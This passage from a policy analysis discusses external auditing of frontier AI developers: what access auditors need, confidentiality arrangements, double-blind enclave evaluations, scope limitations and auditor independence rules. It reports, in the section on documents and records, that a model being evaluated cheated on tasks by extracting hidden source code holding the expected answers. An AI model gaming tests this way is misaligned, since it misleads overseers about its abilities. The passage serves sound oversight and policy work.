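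A drafter should also list the items the auditor will receive, because experts use the access labels differently and a contract that promises only "grey-box access" may guarantee very little. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Experts disagree even more about fine-tuning, or training the model further on the auditor's own examples to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Charnock and colleagues class the basic form as grey-box, Casper and colleagues require something close to white-box access for it, and Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box.

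The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is vaguer still, as it calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make this concrete. The first consists of queries, raw chains of thought, a helpful-only version of the model and basic information about training and safeguards. The second adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own tests. The third adds white-box access and full internal reports. They think companies could provide the second level today, but concede that others may read the code differently.

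### Documents, computing records and staff

An auditor needs test transcripts and scoring rules, as well as final scores, even to judge what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An auditor who received only a company's final scores could not tell which figure to believe.

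Examining training data can reveal problems that a company missed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used datasets and found hateful content and material related to child abuse.

Computing records show how a company used its chips. If the records show 100 million chip-hours and the company's declared projects account for only 70 million, the auditor can ask what used the other 30 million. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is technically hard to do well.

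Interviews can show whether people follow the written procedures. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed this. Interviews work better if the auditor chooses whom to interview and managers stay out of the room.

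### What companies worry about

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. Logs contain customers' personal data, which privacy law protects. Export controls may bar foreign auditors from seeing some information, and a list of weaknesses in a safeguard would help an attacker. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Supervising auditors also takes time from skilled staff and may delay a release.

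Some objections are weaker. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about what a trained model has learned, but Google's argument does not extend to weights or activations. Another objection is that auditors could leak information to competitors. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

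Other industries have ways of handling most of these worries, and a rule can match each arrangement to a particular risk:

- For model weights, the auditor can run tests through an interface on the company's servers, without being able to copy the model. Some combinations of outputs would still let an auditor reconstruct parts of it, so someone has to rule on disputed requests.
- For trade secrets in documents, the company can set up a reading room on its premises and lend the auditor a monitored computer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors similarly work inside nuclear facilities.
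- For secrets that would interest a competitor, the auditor can use a clean team, a practice from company mergers. Only its members see the material, and they stay out of any work where that knowledge would create a conflict, such as advising a competitor.
- For personal data, the auditor's program can search the logs on the company's servers and return only totals, such as the share of flagged conversations that a person reviewed.
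- For national security, the auditor can assign staff with security clearance or leave part of the work to a government institute.

Confidentiality terms support all of these arrangements. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can discipline those who leak. METR (2026) says its precautions include six levels of confidentiality, background checks and a codename for each unreleased model. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers. Staff must not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a denial can also reveal information.

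Such precautions also limit what the public learns. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. The people who know most about a company's safety practices may therefore be the least free to discuss them, so the auditor's right to publish needs separate protection.

### Tests that hide both sides' secrets

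Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on them, and later scores would mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an access arrangement must protect both parties. Normally one of them takes a risk, because either the evaluator sends its questions to the company's servers or the company hands over its model.

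In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried secure enclaves as an alternative, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains how the trial worked. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. It also produces a signed record of its software, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered the software.

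A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed and approved the code. Their servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. After the test, the researcher received the result and the enclave shut down. The process took 28 minutes, and people spent about 27 of them agreeing on what to run.

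The pilot had major limitations. Neither side put a real secret at risk, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, instead of one of its own, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues add that large models would need clusters of chips, and that the timing of messages between the chips might leak information.

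A second pilot, in August 2026, did use real secrets. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

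This is an advance for confidential testing, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the enclaves ran in Google's cloud. Both sides still had to trust whoever verified the enclave. The test it protected was also essentially black-box, and the evaluators had no access to Google's documents, computing records or staff. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar methods and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

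### How much access assessors have received

Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its access terms. Other assessors may have had better or worse terms.

The EU code treats 20 working days as enough for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. Evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model, so the evaluator ends up testing a version that customers never use.

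Auditors may also have less working time than their scheduled access period suggests. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who struggled with tight limits on queries, faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and updates that invalidated earlier results. Some providers switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators.

The range of material that AI companies share with evaluators has grown quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received chains of thought, model internals or training data. Within months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for an assessment that covered one month. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report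 (February to March 2026)*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without guardrails, as well as reports of internal incidents.

Anthropic has also given METR access to some of its records and staff. In 2025 METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For another review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and shared a draft of its own internal review. None of these arrangements appears to have included access to model weights or training data.

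Government institutes have seen more of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, known vulnerabilities and design details. This work is voluntary, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced new testing agreements with the same two institutes.

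Publication rights have improved less evenly. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

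METR did not need the four companies' approval to publish the final report of their joint assessment, although they could redact their own confidential information. Any of the companies could also have withdrawn silently before approving what METR could disclose. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

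An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for access can still criticize it. METR (2026) judged that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing problems such as the sample size of a staff survey. But a company that dislikes such a review can decline the next one, unless a law or long-term contract requires it to take part.

### When the company refuses

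In financial auditing, International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what happens when an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence, which is known as a scope limitation. If the gap could hide a material problem confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means giving none. When managers cause the gap, the auditor must first ask them to remove it, then raise the matter with the board and look for other evidence. In serious cases the auditor may have to resign. Under the US equivalent, AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes significant restrictions.

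The same approach would suit AI audits. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a company tested each of its 12 releases as its policy requires, and the company withholds the records for one minor release. The auditor could give a qualified opinion that covers the other 11. If the company withholds all its computing records, the auditor should disclaim any opinion on whether it ran undisclosed training. In both cases the auditor should state in the report what it asked for, what the company refused and which conclusions the refusal affects.

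Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the two financial standards, but under those, missing evidence leads only to a reservation or to no opinion, and an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. This milder approach is safer for AI, where a refusal may reflect a genuine security concern. Brundage and colleagues also propose quick, independent mediation of such disputes, so that a company cannot stall until the audit ends.

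A disclaimer should have consequences, because a company with something to hide would prefer "no opinion" to a finding that it broke the law. Under the rule, a disclaimer caused by the company should not satisfy the duty to be audited. The rule should also forbid companies from withdrawing silently, because readers then cannot tell a company that pulled out from one that never took part.

### Auditors whom the company did not invite

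Academics, journalists and campaign groups need access too. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) criticise the EU's AI Act for offering researchers and civil society no such right. They want lawmakers to add access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems, and to extend the Digital Services Act's access rules to journalists and non-governmental organisations.

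Without a right of access, researchers tend to study whatever is open to them. Hartmann and colleagues note that Twitter became the most researched social media platform because outsiders could once easily get its data. The same seems to be happening with AI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Only three had no company involvement, and all concerned models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, which outsiders can download and run.

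A more modest remedy is a safe harbour, in which the company promises, or the law requires it, not to ban or sue people who break the terms of use while testing a system in good faith. Some tests depend on this protection. To find out whether a company notices an attacker who spreads a harmful task over several accounts, a researcher has to open those accounts and behave like the attacker. If the company gives the researcher special treatment, the test no longer shows how the company would handle a real attack.

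Companies can fairly object that they cannot always tell a researcher from a criminal, and that criminals would claim to be researchers once caught. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours. These would protect only people who follow established good practice, and victims of real harm would keep a legal remedy. Registering a test in advance with a neutral body would help to tell researchers from criminals without warning the company. But a safe harbour only protects people from punishment and does not oblige a company to hand over documents, so it cannot replace a right of access for claims about training data, computing records or internal decisions.

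## Keeping the auditor independent

An auditor who has seen all the evidence may still soften the conclusion because of ties to the company. Independence rules are meant to remove such ties or, failing that, to ensure that readers know about them.

Accountants distinguish between independence of mind, meaning the auditor's judgement is unbiased, and independence in appearance, meaning a well-informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt that. Nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, so the rules mostly cover things others can check, such as shareholdings, contracts and employment dates.

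### How judgement gets bent

| Tie to the company | How it can affect the audit | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owning its shares | A critical report could reduce the auditor's own savings | Nobody who holds shares may work on the audit |
| Reviewing one's own work | An auditor who designed a safety filter would have to report their own mistake | No auditing of anything the auditor designed, built or ran |
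| Selling it other services | The company can punish a bad report by cancelling a consulting contract | A ban on some services and a cap on fees for the rest |
| Hoping for a job there | The auditor avoids offending a future employer | No job talks during the audit, and a cooling-off period afterwards |
| Long familiarity | The auditor comes to trust the staff and stops checking what they say | Rotation of the people in charge, or of the whole firm |
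| Dependence on its fees | Losing the client would mean dismissing colleagues | Extra review, and eventually a change of auditor, above a set share of income |

An auditor can be biased towards a client without being dishonest. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary. Auditors of AI systems may be especially prone to this bias, because they often have to decide whether a safeguard is "adequate" without an agreed standard.

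Even if a company pays AI evaluators nothing, they can still depend on it for permission to test its next model. Limits on fees do not reduce this dependence.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen had nearly all of these ties to the energy company Enron. Andersen was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited Enron since 1985. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services.

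Some of Andersen's other work for Enron overlapped with what it had to audit. From the mid-1990s, Andersen carried out much of Enron's internal audit, the company's own check on its controls. Enron also kept debts and losses out of its accounts through deals with partnerships that its own executives ran. An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for the deals properly.

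The two companies were also close socially and professionally. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's finance executives, including its chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They kept it despite knowing that its accounting was aggressive. According to a note of the meeting, yearly fees might reach $100 million. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off Enron matters that spring after Enron complained.

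In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the following month. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had meanwhile shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, long after Andersen had stopped auditing.

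Nobody can prove that the fees caused Andersen's failures, since the partners may simply have misjudged the deals. But the case shows that disclosure alone is weak protection. Since 2000, a rule had required US companies to publish what they paid their auditors, so investors could read the $25 million and $27 million figures months before the collapse.

### The rules that followed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Three of its provisions concern the auditor's ties to the company:

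- An audit firm may not sell an audit client any of eight services: bookkeeping, design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management functions, investment services, and legal or other expert work unrelated to the audit. It may sell others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit) approves them beforehand.
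- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely.
- A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives or finance chiefs worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

This last rule lets people change jobs but makes the audit firm lose the client, which gives the firm a reason to watch its own staff. Rules for bank supervisors restrict the individual instead. Charnock and colleagues note that, for one year, certain senior US bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have supervised.

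The European Union added two numerical tests in a regulation of 2014, which covers the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. One measures the auditor's dependence on a client:

fees from the client ÷ the auditor's total fees

If one client provides more than 15 per cent of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee, which considers whether a second auditor should review the work. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the auditor can continue for at most two more years.

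The other test caps fees for permitted non-audit services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If a company paid $500,000, $600,000 and $700,000 for its last three audits, the average is $600,000, and its auditor could sell it up to $420,000 of these services this year.

Andersen would have passed the 15 per cent dependence test, because its worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion and Enron provided well under 1 per cent of it. Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge there, so a drafter could apply the test to the office or team that does the audit as well as to the firm. Andersen would probably have failed the 70 per cent test. If Enron's audit fees in earlier years were no higher than in 2000, the cap on non-audit fees would have been at most $17.5 million, and Andersen earned $27 million from non-audit work.

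The EU also requires companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Congress considered requiring this in 2002 but only ordered a study. Most of the large audit firms and companies that took part expected the costs to exceed the benefits, though both groups had a stake in the outcome.

### Whether the rules improved audits

The research only modestly supports these rules. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as later corrections to the accounts or whether the auditor warned that a struggling company might fail.

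Results on non-audit services are mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies which bought more of these services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. But some of their results weakened when other researchers used different methods. Also in 2002, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

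Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that had corrected their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found no consistent link between these corrections and fees for internal audit or the design of financial systems, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought more tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned from the tax work. Fees for miscellaneous other services were associated with more corrections.

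Changing the partner in charge seems to help auditors find old errors more than it prevents new ones. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found no change in the frequency of new misstatements after US partners rotated, but companies discovered and announced more past ones. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections in the last year before a compulsory handover and in the first year after it. A departing partner may be more careful because a successor will soon look at the files. However, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using confidential data from the US audit regulator, found little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved audits.

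The evidence on changing the whole firm is less favourable. A new firm needs time to learn how the company works. Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

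Some of the clearest evidence on job offers comes from credit rating agencies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts who went to work for a company they had rated with analysts at other agencies who rated the same company. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but not their ratings of other companies. Kempf (2020), by contrast, found that analysts who moved to investment banks were more accurate than their peers, possibly because accuracy helped them get hired. The danger is presumably greatest when the future employer is the company under review.

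Independence rules may still be useful despite these null results. Companies choose how much to buy from their auditors, so comparisons of heavy and light buyers may reflect other differences between them. The studies also mostly measure small changes in the average audit, while the rules are partly meant to prevent rare disasters. And public companies' auditors face lawsuits and, since Sarbanes-Oxley, inspections by a regulator, so ties that do little harm there could do more in AI.

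For AI audits, the research supports starting with low-cost rules. A ban on shareholdings costs little and can be justified without a study. Rotating the lead evaluator is also fairly cheap, though its benefits are uncertain. Compulsory rotation of whole firms would be expensive when there are few firms, and the evidence for it is weak.

### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

Few people know how to evaluate the most capable AI models, and many of them learned to do it at the companies that build them. These companies often pay staff partly in shares, which former employees may still hold. Miles Brundage, who runs the audit think tank AVERI, worked at OpenAI until 2024. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives other examples from the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. It discusses Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on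 policy and ethics.

Readers should be able to find out whether an auditor used to work for the company. Past employment doesn't show that the findings are biased, and former staff often know where to look for problems. Some have left because they disagreed with the company.

Money also reaches evaluators indirectly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the non-profit evaluator received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from that of OpenAI employees. These donations were unconditional, and the policy rules out funding that gives the funder editorial control. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

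The EU's dependence test would not count these donations, because it covers only fees from the client, even though 32 per cent is more than twice the 15 per cent limit. If the donors' wealth is mostly shares in their employer, a finding that hurts the company could also reduce how much they can give. A rule for AI should therefore count donations from a company's staff, founders and major investors together with its fees.

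Large consulting firms depend little on any one client, but they have a conflict of interest because they sell many other services to AI companies and their customers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture to provide evaluators who work inside the company. The two had set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, and a critical evaluation could make those models harder to sell.

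### The terms of AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published its voluntary standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page explains that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the standard comes from the organisations that it governs. Its independence terms include these:

- Evaluators must recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call this "strong guidance".
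- The evaluation organisation must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- It must disclose whether a competitor of the company owns part of it.

The standard also covers who controls the work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies these parts of the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses this in its public reports and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It does not let developers control its research, and it chooses the methods and writes the conclusions itself. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

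The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes stricter conditions for organisations that work inside a developer. Under these conditions, leading AI companies should not own or govern such evaluators, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to conflict with this, although the letter does not specify how much business is significant.

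In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, once consulted for it or are considering a job offer from it. He also argues that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

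He illustrates this with a parody in which the co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from an investor in the company. While the co-founder is evaluating his old company, it offers him a job at four times his salary.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A rule could require evaluators to declare any work for the company in the past two years and to report job offers immediately. A recusal rule would not cover the sister's shares if it borrowed the definition of "immediate family" from US auditing rules, which usually limit it to a spouse or partner and dependants. Future access is harder to secure, because a voluntary standard cannot oblige a company to invite anyone back.

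### California's employment rule

California wrote some of these terms into law in September 2026 with AB 1405, which will apply from 2029 to anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. The bill introduced in 2025 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of completing the audit. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit.

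Under the first version, an auditor who finished on 1 March could not have started work at the company until the following March, but the law as passed lets them start negotiating for a job on 2 March. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore still has a reason to please the company, as long as neither side discusses the job until the audit is finished.

Legislators also narrowed a rule about former employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses the original bill, which would have barred people from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars only those who were materially responsible for, or materially involved in, the subject of the audit in their old job. A former company lawyer could therefore help audit its safety tests the month after leaving, but a former safety tester could not.

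There appears to be no record of why the 12-month ban was dropped. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), a later analysis, says the original ban was meant to prevent "possible collusion". The industry objections it quotes concern other matters, such as the immaturity of AI auditing and duplicate whistleblower protections. In 2026 the legislators behind AB 1405 and SB 813 announced that they were amending their bills to work together, but MLex's account does not mention the employment rule.

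One possible explanation is that California law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The 2025 text had to override that law expressly, which may have made the ban harder to defend. Legislators may also have worried that the ban would discourage people from entering a new profession. If so, they could have kept a shorter ban, or one that covered only top executive and finance jobs at the company, as the Sarbanes-Oxley rule does.

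The enacted law does contain two other useful protections. Auditors may not evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. They also may not have any financial, business or employment tie that "would reasonably be expected" to impair their independence, although a reasonable audit fee alone does not count as such a tie. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence code instead.

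### A 20-person evaluator

Suppose an evaluation organisation has 20 staff and earns $4 million a year. One developer provides $1 million of this, with $600,000 for an annual audit and $400,000 for red-teaming. The amounts have been the same for three years. One employee owns shares in the developer.

| Rule | How it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU dependence test | $1 million ÷ $4 million = 25 per cent, against a limit of 15 | Fails; the auditor must disclose this and can stay at most two more years |
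| EU cap on other services | $400,000 ÷ $600,000 = 67 per cent, against a limit of 70 | Just passes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley service ban | Red-teaming is not on the list, but resembles internal audit if the developer relies on it as its own safety check | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley partner rotation | Two senior people must hand over after five years | Passes for now, but the organisation needs two qualified successors |
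| AEF-1 on shares | The employee must stay out of the evaluation | Passes if the employee is recused |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Red-teaming for the developer brings in a tenth of the organisation's income | Probably fails |
| AB 1405 on self-review | The auditor may not assess its own red-teaming | Fails if the audit covers that work |
| AB 1405 on other interests | The audit fee is allowed, but the law does not exempt the red-teaming fee or the shares | Depends on whether they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |

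Whether the organisation meets the 70 per cent cap depends heavily on how it labels its work. If it recorded another $12,000 of the $1 million as red-teaming, it would exceed the cap. A rule should therefore define which testing belongs to the audit. Red-teaming that the auditor designs to answer an audit question is part of the audit. If the developer orders red-teaming from the auditor, uses it to improve the model and then cites it as evidence of safety, the auditor reviews its own work.

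Giving up the red-teaming would remove the self-review problem but not quite end the financial dependence. The developer would still provide $600,000 of $3.6 million, or 16.7 per cent. The share would fall to exactly 15 per cent only if the organisation replaced the lost $400,000 with work for other clients.

The employee's shares are easier to deal with. A recused employee should not work on the audit, have access to its files or influence the pay or promotion of the people who do it. A junior researcher can be recused in this way, but the director of a 20-person organisation can't, and would have to sell the shares. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so a rule might allow a few months, during which someone else takes charge of the audit.

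### Would strict rules leave enough auditors?

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Charnock and colleagues note that relatively few organisations are qualified to carry out reviews inside AI companies. Experts with a small, known conflict of interest could produce a better audit than people who have no ties to the company but little expertise.

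The arithmetic of the EU's dependence test supports this objection. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent of its income. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the White House agreement would get 16.7 per cent from each, and so would exceed the limit with every client. A large accounting or consulting firm would pass easily, as Andersen would have done. If applied alone, the test would favour big firms that sell many other services over specialists.

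Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it excludes nobody. Brundage and colleagues want it to be compulsory for financial relationships. But disclosure can backfire. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Enron's investors also did little with the published fees. Disclosure is most useful when somebody can act on it, such as a regulator with the power to reject the auditor.

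If a conflict affects only one person, that person can be recused without excluding the whole organisation. Subcontracting helps when the only available expert on a subject is at an organisation with a conflict, or when no single auditor has all the necessary skills. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a consortium or specialist subcontractors if one lead organisation remains accountable, so the lead auditor could, for example, bring in a conflict-free specialist for the red-teaming. Subcontractors must meet the same independence rules, or an auditor could hand the most sensitive part of the work to someone with shares in the company.

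Rules can also be lighter for small organisations. US regulators don't require partner rotation at audit firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners, provided the audit regulator reviews each of those clients' audits at least every three years. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small evaluator could use written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. They would still ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, by analogy with Sarbanes-Oxley.

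A drafter could phase in the rules according to how many auditors each would exclude. From the first day, the law could ban auditors from accepting payment that depends on the findings, reviewing their own work, and holding shares in the auditee or discussing jobs with it during the audit, since these bans exclude very few people. A limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one auditee could start at 40 per cent, for instance, and fall to 15 per cent over five years as more companies need audits. The law should fix these dates in advance, because evaluators that benefit from a temporary exemption will have a reason to lobby to extend it. Even the final limit would leave the auditee paying the auditor, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that philanthropic money is too unpredictable to replace those fees.

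## Choosing what is audited, who audits it and who pays

Limits on fees make an auditor less dependent on each client, but the client usually still picks the auditor and can replace it. A rule can change this, but it has to specify which companies or systems need an audit, who picks the auditor and who pays. These decisions are separate. For example, a regulator can pick the auditor even if the company pays.

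### When an audit is due

A fixed threshold is the simplest trigger for an audit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can work out in advance whether the rules cover them, and there is little for regulators to dispute.

Computing power is only a rough measure of a model's danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules counted the operations used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. But developers now gain much of their progress from later training by trial and error, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A small model trained on specialised data, such as biology, could also be dangerous even if it is far below the computing threshold. Brundage and colleagues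 recommend that lawmakers make any threshold easy to change, and suggest that expert regulators could quickly exempt companies it covers by mistake.

A second option is to rank companies by risk. The Indian state of Gujarat sorts factories by what they make, where their waste water goes and how much of it there is. The most polluting group needs an audit by an engineering college or similar institution, the next group needs one by a private firm, and smaller polluters need none. A regulator could rank AI developers by what their models can do, how many people use the models and which tools the models control. This would reflect risk more closely than a count of operations, but companies would dispute their rank, and the regulator might need an audit to rank them correctly.

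Incidents can also trigger audits. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices, and products with repeated complaints get a further inspection. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. People affected by AI may not even know that a company used an algorithm. Audits triggered by incidents also come too late to prevent a disaster that nobody can undo.

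Random selection makes it harder for a company to prepare only the parts that an auditor will see. In an experiment in Gujarat, inspectors re-checked a random fifth of auditors' pollution readings. AI auditors could choose at random which releases, safeguards or weeks of logs to examine within each company. Choosing the companies themselves at random would make little sense, because there are so few that skipping one for a year would leave a large gap in coverage.

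A drafter can combine several triggers. For example, the rules can require a yearly audit for companies that meet a threshold, an extra audit after an incident, and random selection of the records the auditor opens.

### The EU's terms for external evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), combines a threshold with a comparison of risks. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

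Companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise it. The reference model must have gone on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment.
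- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator, even though it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception applies to each risk separately, so a new model might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as covering models "already proven comparably safe". That wording is too favourable, because the company makes the comparison itself and justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

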